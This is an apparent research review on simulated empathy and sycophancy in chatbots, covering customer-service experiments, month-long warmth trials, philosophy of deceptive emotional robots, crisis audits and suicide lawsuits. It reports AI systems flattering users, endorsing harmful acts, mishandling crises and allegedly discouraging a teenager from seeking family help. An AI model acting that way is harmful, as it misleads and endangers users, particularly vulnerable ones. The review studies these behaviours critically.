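Recent experiments suggest that customers often dislike sympathy from a machine, though not for the reason Picard gave. The University of South Florida's *USF study reveals chatbots with empathy can worsen customer reactions* (2026) describes three experiments by Elizabeth Han, Dezhi Yin and Han Zhang, which included conversations with a chatbot built on a language model. When chatbots acknowledged and mirrored customers' negative feelings, customers were often annoyed at having their boundaries crossed, a response psychologists call reactance. They thought the chatbot less competent and were less satisfied with the service. Empathy from a human employee remained effective, according to the university's *When an empathetic chatbot can make things worse* (2026).

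Picard's imaginary customer learns from repeated disappointment, but these customers objected straight away. They disliked having a machine recognise and respond to their emotions at all. Surveys have found a similar dislike of emotion-reading cameras. This dislike may also help explain why CASPER did better. It asked players how frustrated they were, repeated the answer and let them correct it, so it never claimed to have noticed anything they had not told it.

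The results may also differ because the researchers measured different things. Han and her colleagues looked at how customers judged the chatbot and the service. Klein's clear result was about how long players stayed, and their ratings showed no benefit either. A customer might find a chatbot's sympathy irritating and still be slower to ask for a refund.

*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) examined how customers respond to empathy and apologies, using the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden person plays the part of an automated system. Participants who believed they were dealing with a machine responded to empathy with gratitude only 11.3 per cent of the time. Apologies were followed by gratitude more often, at 23.5 per cent, but also by anger slightly more often, at 7.2 per cent compared with 4.5. An agent that apologises admits that something has gone wrong, rather than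 only describing the customer's mood. The study also found that an agent that worked hard to cheer customers up did hardly any better than a less engaged one.

People's reactions also depend on how upset they are and whether they know who wrote the message. In *When customers know it's AI*, an experiment set in online food delivery, participants judged identical replies to routine and emotionally charged complaints. They thought the AI competent in the routine cases but its empathy inauthentic in the charged ones, especially when they knew an AI had written the reply. This goes against the expectation, drawn from Reeves and Nass, that telling people they are dealing with a machine will make little difference. It also means that simulated empathy did worst with the most upset customers, the group Klein had designed it for.

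The research is mixed. *No Hard Feelings*, a preprint on voice assistants in services such as banking, refers in its subtitle to the "protective power" of AI empathy when service fails. Whether customers tolerate or resent sympathy from a machine may well depend on the setting.

Chatbots still often apologise without changing their position. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined how language models reply when users dispute their claims. About a third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 58.7 per cent of those stood by the original claim. Replies without an apology did so only a little more often, 68.1 per cent of the time. Apologies appeared in 42.4 per cent of replies to stronger challenges and 22.5 per cent of replies to mild ones. An apology from a chatbot is therefore a poor sign that it has corrected anything, although standing by a claim is the right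 response when the user is mistaken.

In customer service, then, the reassurance has held, but for a different reason. Machine sympathy often fails to win customers over, mainly because they find it intrusive or false from the start. None of these experiments followed the same customers through repeated unsolved problems, the situation Picard described. "Computational Prozac" is also untested. To test it, researchers would need to know whether customers who receive sympathy give up refunds or complaints they would otherwise have pursued. Companies that run service chatbots could find this out from their own records.

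### Flattery that seems unbiased

Better evidence supports Klein's worry about unnoticed influence, though that evidence concerns agreement more than sympathy. Researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate users more than the facts or good advice warrant. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people to test how sycophancy affects users and whether they notice it.

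*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with a chatbot. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to affirm their views, some with one instructed to question them, and some with one that had no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second, with 1,019 people, extended the test to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183, used models from three companies and separated two things a flattering chatbot does: supplying facts that support the user's side and telling the user that they are right.

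People who talked to the sycophantic chatbots became more extreme in their opinions and more certain of them. They also rated themselves further above average on qualities such as intelligence and empathy. Yet they regarded these chatbots as unbiased, while people who talked to the disagreeable chatbots thought those were highly biased. The one-sided facts accounted for the change in opinions, and the validation accounted for people's enjoyment.

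Participants could be influenced without suspecting anything, as Klein had warned. However, the conversations were short and mostly about politics, where people also tend to think a newspaper is fair when it agrees with them. The experiments did not test whether a flattering person would have escaped suspicion just as easily, or whether users would have become suspicious after a month. Labelling the chatbot as an AI might not help much. Cheng and colleagues found that telling people a flattering reply came from an AI did not weaken its effect, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

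### A month with a friendly machine

Testing the prediction that people will learn to see through machine sympathy takes studies that last longer than one conversation. The most detailed is by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of the same language model and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The versions ranged from cold and formal to strongly "relationship-seeking". The warmer ones joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed interest in getting to know the user.

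The researchers controlled this warmth with a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers added to or subtracted from the model's internal calculations. Adding more made the model warmer, so they could set different levels of warmth. Users also found it harder to talk the model out of its manner than if it had only been given written instructions. Some participants discussed personal and emotional subjects, and the others discussed British policy debates.

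At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the difference had shrunk to 4 points, as participants tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grew to like the cold ones. They did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful overall, and this did not change over the month.

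Signs of attachment grew as the appeal faded, so the results are less favorable to Klein and Picard than the fading appeal alone would suggest. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended. This sadness rose in all groups, and faster among users of the relationship-seeking versions, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Those users also became more interested in having an AI companion in future, by about 6 points compared with users of the cold versions, but their sense that the AI understood them declined. After four weeks the researchers found no benefit to their emotional health or social lives.

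At the end of the study, Kirk and colleagues also let participants take extra time to say goodbye to the AI, and 44 per cent did. Their odds of doing so were twice those of a separate group who had talked to it only once, although people were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Users of the warm versions were no more likely on average to say goodbye than users of the cold ones, so this behaviour is weaker evidence for an effect of warmth than the questionnaires are.

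The researchers sorted people into four groups by whether their liking for the AI and their sadness at parting had gone up or down. About 23 per cent liked it less but missed it more, which the researchers regarded as a possible sign of dependency. This figure includes users of the cold versions, and ordinary ups and downs would put some people in each group, so the comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed the pattern. Among people who also talked about emotional subjects, there was one extra person for every 11.

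Getting bored with a chatbot is different from seeing through it, and these participants had no broken product to remind them that it wasn't helping. Even so, the trial undermines the reassurance's assumption that sympathy stops affecting people once they no longer find it charming. Some users stayed attached after the charm wore off, much as Picard suspected they might with a virtual friend.

People liked the most relationship-seeking version less than a moderate one and became less attached to it. The researchers also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that models became more relationship-seeking each year. The typical 2025 model was closer to the moderate setting, which had the strongest effects, than to the extreme one. This gives some support to Klein's fear about more effective programs, because a developer who avoids excessive warmth also removes one reason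 for users to be suspicious.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found even less sign of resistance. In their three-week trial, 1,364 American adults either used no AI or had twelve conversations with a chatbot that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. The chatbot users discussed unwise things they had done or were considering, such as neglecting their sleep, so a chatbot that simply agreed could harm them. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt better understood from the start, and this feeling grew faster over the three weeks than it did among users of the neutral one. The chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, so it was not accumulating information about them.

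The two trials differ on whether people feel more or less understood over time, possibly because the chatbots behaved differently. Kirk's warm versions talked about themselves and claimed experiences that a program cannot have had, and people may tire of this after a few weeks. Ibrahim's sycophantic chatbot took the user's side, which people may tire of more slowly, but no trial has yet compared the two behaviors directly.

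In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot, without labels, and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Some may have noticed that it was just agreeing with them and liked it for that reason, in which case seeing through the sympathy would not protect them. However, each conversation lasted only three turns, and nearly half the participants preferred a chatbot that did not flatter them.

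Picard's exception has therefore held up better than her general claim that people will quickly wise up, which has so far failed for conversational AI. The sympathetic and agreeable machines in these trials kept some of their influence for as long as the researchers watched. But the trials lasted only three or four weeks, and people may use a chatbot for months or years, so the results can't settle whether disillusion comes late or, as Klein feared, hardly ever.

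## The impression that the machine cares

Philosophers writing in the 2000s asked whether a machine that displays feelings it does not have deceives its users, and whether the comfort they take from it does them any good. The answer matters for safeguards because telling users that the machine does not care should prevent the harm if it comes from a false belief that the machine does. This will protect them much less if displays of sympathy affect even people who don't hold that belief.

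### Sparrow's robot dogs

The debate began with toys, and in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, Sparrow (2002) attacked the idea that robot pets could keep lonely old people company. Sony was then advertising its robot dog AIBO as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". Sparrow accepted that people would grow fond of such machines and might be happier for it, but he argued that fondness is valuable only when it has a suitable object. A real dog that runs to the door may be pleased to see its owner, but a robot dog experiences nothing, so an owner who feels loved by it is mistaken. Sparrow thought people have a weak duty to themselves to see the world accurately. He judged manufacturers more harshly if they intended or foresaw the mistake, since they would be encouraging it.

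Robert and Linda Sparrow extended the argument to robot carers in *In the hands of machines?* (2006). They used the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that gives people a convincing illusion of a better life. The Sparrows argued that most people would refuse to enter it because they want real love and friendship, not just the belief that they have them. Someone inside would be happier but no better off. Similarly, they argued, old people who feel cared for by a robot are deluded about what it offers, and the delusion does not serve their well-being. The Sparrows allowed that people who are not deluded might still enjoy a robot, but compared this to having an interesting view from the window.

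The argument is that people feel cared for by a machine only if they are mistaken about it, and that comfort based on a mistake is no real benefit. Experiments can test only the first claim, because the second is about value.

Sparrow expected many owners to say they knew their pet was a robot. He replied that if they still loved it as they would a real animal, they must subconsciously hold mistaken beliefs about it. This makes his claim that owners are deceived very hard to refute, because those who deny being deceived still count as deceived. *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality* offers a simpler explanation: feelings for a robot pet may resemble feelings for characters in fiction. People cry over a novel without believing, even subconsciously, that its heroine exists. The paper still warns that widespread use of artificial companions could lead people to lose valuable ways of living.

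### Coeckelbergh's reply

Mark Coeckelbergh's 2012 article *Are emotional robots deceptive?* argues mostly against the charge that emotional machines deceive, although Cowie's survey of the field cites him alongside Sparrow as a source of it. The article divides the charge into three claims: that the robots intend to deceive, that their emotions are unreal, and that they pretend to be a kind of thing they are not.

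Coeckelbergh answered the claim about intention by pointing out that a robot without consciousness intends nothing, and that its designers usually just want people to find it easy to communicate with. Deliberate illusions can also be harmless, as in children's films with talking rabbits. He agreed with the Sparrows that using a robot to reduce human contact in a care home is a moral problem, but he did not think it should be called deception.

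Coeckelbergh's answer to the objection that a robot's emotions are unreal depends on what "real" means. He conceded that they are artificial in origin, but doubted that this matters to someone who enjoys the exchange. Critics may instead mean that a real emotion expresses an inner self. He replied that the inner self is a fairly recent idea in Western thought, and that human emotions do not obviously express one either.

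The claim about pretending assumes a sharp line between what a thing is and how it appears, which Coeckelbergh questioned. The same robot can appear as a machine in a laboratory and as a companion at home, and he saw no obvious reason to give priority to how it appears in the laboratory. He added that philosophers who tell contented users their experience is an illusion are at least as paternalistic as people who give robots to the elderly for their own good.

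He suggested asking whether an emotional response is "appropriate" to its social context instead of whether it is authentic. People and robots would have to learn what is appropriate case by case. He presented this as speculation about the future. For the present, he advised designers who want users' trust to build robots that do not seem deceptive.

The reply works well for toys and films, where people lose little by playing along. It is weaker for commercial chatbots. Coeckelbergh thought bad intentions were rare because designers want users to accept their robots, but a company can want acceptance and still seek to profit from users' loneliness. It is also hard to treat the two appearances as equals when someone is in danger, because a chatbot that seems like a companion still cannot help in person. Coeckelbergh's own standard covers this case, since a tender message that leaves a person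 in danger is hardly appropriate.

### Taking the part for the whole

Cowie took a position between the two. He doubted that people treat every sign of emotion as a statement about an inner feeling, since nobody thinks it dishonest to whistle in the dark or objects that a doll's smile has no happiness behind it. But he thought it plainly wrong to engineer a system to make people believe something false, such as that an unsuitable financial product is right for them. The difficult cases in between are displays of emotion that are not false statements but mislead people about how the system will behave. People do object to these, he wrote, particularly when they affect what people choose to do.

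Cowie called the underlying error *pars pro toto*, Latin for "the part for the whole". In people, the signs of caring usually come together. A neighbour who looks worried and asks what happened will probably also drive you to hospital. A machine can look worried and ask the question without being able to do the rest. Cowie's example was an animated teacher or companion whose face and voice give an impression of caring. The impression may help it do its job, but a user may gradually come to expect other kinds of caring behaviour and rely on the machine for help it cannot provide.

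Cowie accepted that such users are in a sense deceiving themselves, but he thought designers could hardly disclaim responsibility for an inference so typically human. He expected the problem to be worst among users without full adult judgement. He knew of no straightforward way to prevent it, and recommended that designers ask users or their representatives in advance what users might misunderstand.

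His account has the advantage that it can be checked. Anyone can find out whether a machine will call an ambulance, but nobody knows how to settle every dispute about whether it feels something. A user can also be right about whether a machine has feelings and still be wrong about whether it will call an ambulance. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) later drew a similar distinction for robots. A robot's appearance and behaviour can lead people to overestimate what it can do or to imagine that it is sentient, and both errors can encourage misplaced trust.

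### A month with Laura

The best early evidence on whether people must be deceived to feel cared for came from Tim Bickmore's relational agent, an animated exercise adviser called Laura. Bickmore and colleagues (2005) describe a trial held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in late 2002. Of the 101 people who started, 91 completed the first week, and 69 per cent of these were students. Participants wanted to become more active and were asked to use the program at home every day for 30 days.

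All participants recorded their exercise, set goals and could read advice about walking. A control group of 31 did this through web forms alone. Another 27 also had a daily conversation of five to ten minutes with a businesslike version of Laura, which discussed their goals and suggested ways round obstacles. The remaining 33 talked to a relational version, which gave the same advice but also made small talk, used their first names, joked, expressed sympathy when they felt unwell and appeared to move closer on the screen. Users replied mostly by choosing from menus, so Laura rarely had to interpret unexpected remarks.

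The relational Laura did not pose as a person. She expressed sympathy but claimed no other emotions and no life story, and one of her jokes began "If I actually had a mouth". Even so, at the end of the month 69 per cent of her users chose the most sentimental goodbye available, "Take care Laura, I'll miss you", compared with 35 per cent of those who had talked to the businesslike version. They also liked her more, rating her 5.21 out of 7 on average compared with 4.61, and were keener to continue working with her.

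The main questionnaire came from psychotherapy research, where it measures how well a therapist and client work together. Scores on the part that measures emotional bond were higher for the relational Laura, by about 0.2 points out of 7 on day 7 and 0.3 on day 27. The researchers tested for a difference only in the predicted direction (a one-sided test), and the day 7 result would not have been statistically significant in the usual two-sided test.

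| Statement | Day 7 | Day 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Laura likes me | Relational version higher | Relational version higher |
| Laura is genuinely concerned about my welfare | No clear difference | Relational version higher |
| Laura and I trust one another | No clear difference | Relational version higher |
| Laura cares about me even when I do things she does not approve of | No clear difference | Relational version higher |
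| I am confident in Laura's ability to help me | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Picard wrote in 2003 that users rated the relational agent higher on trust, respect and caring on both days. The later article supports this only for day 27. More importantly, she observed that users "(rightfully) doubted" that Laura had feelings or really cared.

*Towards Caring Machines* (Bickmore and Picard, 2004) reports that, when asked whether Laura cared about them, many users said yes but qualified it, as in "Yes, as much as a computer can care." Others found the question odd or answered no. One user "detested" her. Another did not know whether Laura had feelings but was happy because the program had worked.

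If comfort depended on a false belief about the machine's feelings, people who doubted those feelings should have been largely unaffected by Laura's manner. The trial suggests that they were affected but does not prove it, because the researchers interviewed only 28 people and did not report whether the doubters were the ones who gave high ratings. They also asked whether Laura cared "in her own unique way", which a sceptic could accept as a description of a friendly program. Sparrow could still say that the users were deceived subconsciously, but the goodbye and the ratings are not independent evidence of such a belief. Reeves and Nass's explanation, that people respond socially to social behaviour whatever they believe about its source, fits the results at least as well.

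Emotional manipulation therefore may not require users to believe that the machine has feelings. Bickmore and colleagues report that most of the users who described how Laura motivated them felt answerable to her and expected to feel guilty if they missed their targets. Guilt towards a character that users know is software could serve many purposes. In this trial the purpose was exercise, which the users had chosen for themselves, so Laura's influence was not manipulation. Bickmore and Picard recognised that somebody could use the same techniques to make people feel cared for and then exploit them.

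The warmth did not make people exercise more, either. In the last week, users of the relational Laura were active for at least half an hour on 6.22 days on average, compared with 6.25 for users of the businesslike one. The warmth also did not clearly increase users' confidence in her ability to help, so there is little sign of the error that Cowie later described. But the trial was small, and Laura had one narrow job. Her menus also kept users from asking for anything she could not handle, whereas people can type anything to a modern chatbot.

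### When people know that the comfort comes from a machine

Language models have since made simulated empathy far more convincing. *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction*, a review, summarises 15 healthcare studies in which evaluators compared written replies without knowing who had produced them. In 13 of the studies, they rated the AI's replies as more empathic than those of human practitioners. These ratings measure the quality of the wording but not how readers react when they know the source, so other researchers have varied the stated author as well as the actual one.

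*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarises one such experiment. AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but when both were accurately labelled, people felt equally heard by humans and by the AI. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes another experiment, in which every reply came from an AI but the researchers labelled some of them as human. Participants found the replies labelled human more empathic. The more they suspected that AI had edited a "human" reply, the less empathic they found it.

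*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), an experiment on relationship advice, did not find this penalty. The prediction was that readers would prefer human advice, but they rated the AI's advice higher on overall quality, understanding and motivation to help, regardless of how it was labelled. The label may have been too easy to miss, since 288 participants (31 per cent) failed a check of whether they remembered the task. The result is therefore weak evidence that labels make no difference.

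Together, the experiments suggest that an AI label usually removes some of the comfort but leaves much of it. This counts against the Sparrows' factual claim, which implies that people who know a machine wrote the reply should not feel cared for by it. Further evidence comes from a study of 25-minute conversations that *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* also summarises. People benefited from disclosing their feelings whether they believed their partner was a person or an AI. Much of the benefit may come from putting feelings into words, which requires no illusion about the listener.

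None of this refutes the Sparrows' claim about value, because ratings cannot show that feeling heard is as good as being heard. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* also suggests that people share some of the Sparrows' preference when they have a choice, though a lonely person at three in the morning may not have one.

### Reminders that a chatbot is not a person

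Some laws now require companion chatbots to remind users that they are talking to software. The experiments on labels are only a rough guide to whether these reminders help, because most tested a label on a short piece of writing. A reminder interrupts a conversation that may have gone on for months, and the user chose a chatbot knowing what it was.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026 that reminding users a chatbot is not human may be ineffective and sometimes harmful. People who seek out a chatbot already know this, and some confide in it because a machine will not judge them or gossip. Reminding isolated people that their only confidant is not a person could make them feel more alone. That harm is plausible, but this was an opinion article and did not test it. There is better evidence that reminders do little. Cheng and colleagues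 found that an AI label did not weaken the effect of flattery, and users became attached to Laura even though the agent joked about having no mouth.

Cowie's analysis suggests a further reason to expect little from such notices. "I am not a person" corrects a belief that most users do not hold, and leaves out what the chatbot will do if the user is in danger. Someone who understands that ChatGPT is a program could still assume that it would alert the police. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was not doing this in cases of self-harm. A notice that explained this would address the mistake Cowie had in mind, though a person in distress might not take it in.

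### Chatbots and users in crisis

Cowie's warning matters most in a crisis, when a user can die if a chatbot sounds concerned but doesn't provide help. Several research teams have tested chatbots by posing as users at risk. Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski (2025), in *Scientific Reports*, sent messages expressing increasing suicidal risk to 29 chatbots, including apps sold for mental health. None met their standard for an adequate response. About half met a looser standard, and the rest were inadequate. Although giving correct emergency contact details doesn't require empathy, the chatbots often failed to do it.

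Brewster and colleagues (2025), in *JAMA Network Open*, posed as teenagers and described emergencies such as suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use. General-purpose assistants responded appropriately in more than four out of five conversations, but companion apps, which are designed to give the strongest impression of caring, did so in only about one in five. This is close to what Cowie feared, and it involves the young users he was most worried about.

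Performance also varies with how obvious the danger is. McBain and colleagues (2025), mainly at the research organisation RAND, compared three leading chatbots' responses to 30 questions related to suicide with clinicians' judgement. ChatGPT and Claude handled questions that posed very low or very high risk much as the clinicians thought they should, but were inconsistent on those in between. This inconsistency matters a great deal because people in crisis often speak indirectly.

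These audits tested systems that companies have since replaced. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated model behaved as the company wanted in 91 per cent of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. A 9 per cent failure rate is still high, although the company had chosen these conversations because they were hard. The audits also show only that a caring manner can come without adequate help. They don't measure how many users had counted on that help, which is the other half of Cowie's warning.

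### Garcia and Raine

Two American lawsuits concern users who allegedly did rely on a chatbot. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. Character Technologies runs the companion app Character.AI. Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February. She alleged that the app's characters had presented themselves as a real person, a therapist and a lover, that he had become dependent on them, and that the app did not respond properly when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

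In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. At that stage a court assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would justify a claim, so Conway made no finding about what happened. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no jury would decide whether the chatbot had contributed to his death.

The New York Times reported in 2024 that Setzer knew the character he was attached to was not a real person, and that his chats appeared below a notice that everything the characters said was made up. If that account is right, he had the kind of reminder that lawmakers now favour. His case shows that someone can read such a reminder and remain deeply attached, though one case cannot establish how often reminders fail.

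Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him harmful information. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but that nobody intervened. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than a hundred times.

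The two sides' accounts of the referrals can both be true. A chatbot can keep recommending a helpline while continuing a conversation that makes calling one seem less necessary. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a general statement that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Cowie had worried about users who gradually come to rely on a machine that seems to care, and they are the users most likely to have such conversations.

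## Flattery and sycophancy

A program can also please its users by praising them. In 1997 B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass tested whether compliments from a computer work even on people who know the compliments mean nothing. Computers of the time flattered people only if a programmer had written the compliments in advance. Today's chatbots often praise users or take their side without being instructed to, and researchers have begun to measure how often they do this and how it affects people.

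### The guessing game

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people cooperate with a computer on a task. As Miura and Nittono describe it in *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection*, each player thought of an animal, and the computer asked yes-or-no questions before guessing the animal. After a wrong guess, the player typed in a new question to help the computer do better, and the computer responded to it.

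The experimenters told some players that the compliments they received had a basis (sincere praise) and told others that the compliments did not depend on what they typed (flattery). The rest received generic feedback. Everyone then filled in questionnaires about their mood, their own performance, the interaction and the computer.

Flattered players reported a better mood than those who received generic feedback. They also thought they had performed better, and they rated both the interaction and the computer more highly. Players who received sincere praise responded in much the same way. Fogg and Nass concluded that flattery from a computer can have the same general effects as flattery from a person.

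The study split 41 people into three groups of about 14. Groups this small can reveal a large effect, so the result is reasonable evidence that empty compliments improved people's mood and opinions. It is poor evidence that flattery works as well as sincere praise, because such small groups could easily miss a real difference between the two. The questionnaires also could not show whether flattered people would act differently.

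Miura and Nittono, at Hiroshima University, repeated the game with 60 students and analysed the results from 50. They told all the students that the computer's comments were random. The flattered students felt calmer than the others, but they liked the computer no more than students who received no comments, rating it 4.61 out of 7 compared with 4.58. Criticism lowered the rating to 3.69. The computer then asked how many more animals the students would describe for its database, and flattery made no clear difference to their answers.

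Flattery also failed to change behaviour in a quiz that the same researchers gave to 72 other students. When the computer sometimes suggested that an answer was wrong, students who had received praise were no more willing to switch. Some found the praise annoying or hard to believe, and the researchers suspected that they had taken it as sarcasm. Miura and Nittono also summarise a 2004 experiment by Johnson, Gardner and Wiles, in which flattery improved the mood of experienced computer users but did not make them like the computer more. Across these studies, the effect on mood was more consistent than the effect on liking, and there is little evidence that compliments alone made people follow the computer's suggestions.

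### How researchers measure sycophancy

Sycophancy includes agreeing with users as well as complimenting them, and the simplest tests measure agreement with a stated belief. A researcher asks a model for the capital of France, then asks again with the remark "I think the answer is London" added, and checks whether the answer changes. For questions of opinion, the researcher counts how often the model's reply matches the user's stated view.

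Another kind of test measures whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) escalates the objections in four steps, from simple disagreement to a rebuttal with a citation. The score counts only changes from right to wrong, since a model should correct its mistakes.

Neither test works well when someone asks whether they behaved badly towards a friend, because there is no agreed answer to check against. Researchers instead look for social sycophancy, which means affirming the user's actions or self-image too readily. One method compares the model's replies with human judgements of the same behaviour. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) also scores whether a reply offers emotional validation, avoids direct advice, or accepts the user's framing of the problem. For moral judgements, it gives the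 model the same conflict from each side, because a model that sides with whoever is asking is not judging the conflict on its merits.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

The most prominent study of social sycophancy, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Science*. It began by testing 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, and reported that they affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. This appears to mean 49 percentage points, because the paper's charts show differences from the human rate.

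The researchers used three collections of messages:

- On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do 39 per cent of the time. The models' rate was 48 per cent higher.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, the models affirmed the poster's actions 51 per cent of the time. The researchers had chosen only posts where the forum had decided against the poster, so the human rate was zero by design.
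- On 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47 per cent of the time.

The human answers came from strangers online. A friend might well have taken the asker's side more often, so the comparison does not show that chatbots are more flattering than the people users would otherwise confide in. Results on the Reddit posts were similar when paid online workers made the judgements instead.

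Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how this kind of support affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where the Reddit forum had found the poster at fault. They read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum, and wrote a message to the other person involved. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the difference between people who received sycophantic replies and those who received critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

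| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repairing the conflict meant apologising, taking steps to improve matters or changing one's behaviour. The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had settled views about them. When participants wrote to the other person, about 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50 per cent after a sycophantic one. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain part of the difference.

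Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They trusted the sycophantic AI's competence 6 to 8 per cent more and its integrity 6 to 9 per cent more, and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again. Using warm or neutral wording did not change the effect on their judgement of the conflict. Labelling a reply as AI-generated lowered people's trust in it but did not reduce its influence on them.

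Cheng and colleagues' experiments compared an AI that approved with one that disapproved. They had no neutral version, because participants often took neutral replies as approval, and no group that went without advice. The results show that a sycophantic chatbot leaves people less willing to make amends than a critical one does, but not whether people would have been better off without a chatbot.

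### Compared with no advice at all

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included the missing comparison. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with someone else. After saying which way they were leaning, they either talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic, or decided without a conversation.

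The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning, and it gave 63 per cent more supporting arguments than opposing ones. Yet people who began with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chatbot. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3 per cent had expected the chatbot to drive people further apart.

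This is probably because a biased adviser can still be informative. The chatbot told people things they had not considered, and it made them more accurate on questions with a correct answer. People who used AI at least once a week moved further from their initial leanings than others did, which suggests that experienced users may learn to discount the bias. The extra-sycophantic chatbot moderated people's views less, but it did not leave them further apart than people who received no advice.

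These results limit what anyone can conclude from the experiments on political opinions by Rathje, Ye and colleagues. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that ordinary models did not change people's attitudes there, and that only models explicitly told to agree or disagree sometimes did. But they do not rule out the harm that Cheng and colleagues found. Someone deciding how to invest usually wants the right answer, while someone describing a quarrel may want to hear that the other person was at fault. Cheng and colleagues also matched the chatbot in their live experiment to the endorsement rates of leading commercial models, so it was not unusually flattering.

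The studies' findings also conflict on what users want. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, whereas Cheng's participants preferred approval to criticism. These findings can both be true if people like agreement up to a point and current models are already near it.

### Praise and agreement together

Too much flattery can make people suspicious. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026) tested the effects of praise and agreement separately. In the experiment, 224 Americans each discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot for about six minutes. The chatbot gave a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. It then either argued the participant's side or continued to present both sides, and in each case it either complimented the participant or kept a neutral tone. Afterwards, participants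 rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, from 1 to 7.

| Tone | Argued the participant's side | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with users made the neutral chatbot seem more authentic and the complimentary one seem less authentic. The researchers found the same pattern for trust in their statistical analysis. One participant compared the chatbot that praised and agreed to a "yes man". Another, who had talked to the neutral version that agreed, thought it agreed because he was "making good points". A company could therefore make its chatbot's agreement more convincing by removing the compliments.

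The evidence for this is modest. The interaction between praise and agreement was small, and participants barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary chatbot 4.97 out of 7 for how complimentary it was and the neutral one 4.81. The conversations also did not significantly change people's overall attitudes to self-driving cars. But Cheng and colleagues found a weak version of the same pattern, in which sycophancy increased people's trust in the AI's integrity less when the AI had a warm, humanlike style. The same pattern might also explain why some of Miura and Nittono's students resented praise for their quiz answers.

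### Warmth and accuracy

Companies often want their chatbots to sound friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether making chatbots sound friendly also changes what they say. They took 3,667 replies from real conversations with ChatGPT and instructed a model to rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested each one, before and after this training, on medical questions, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

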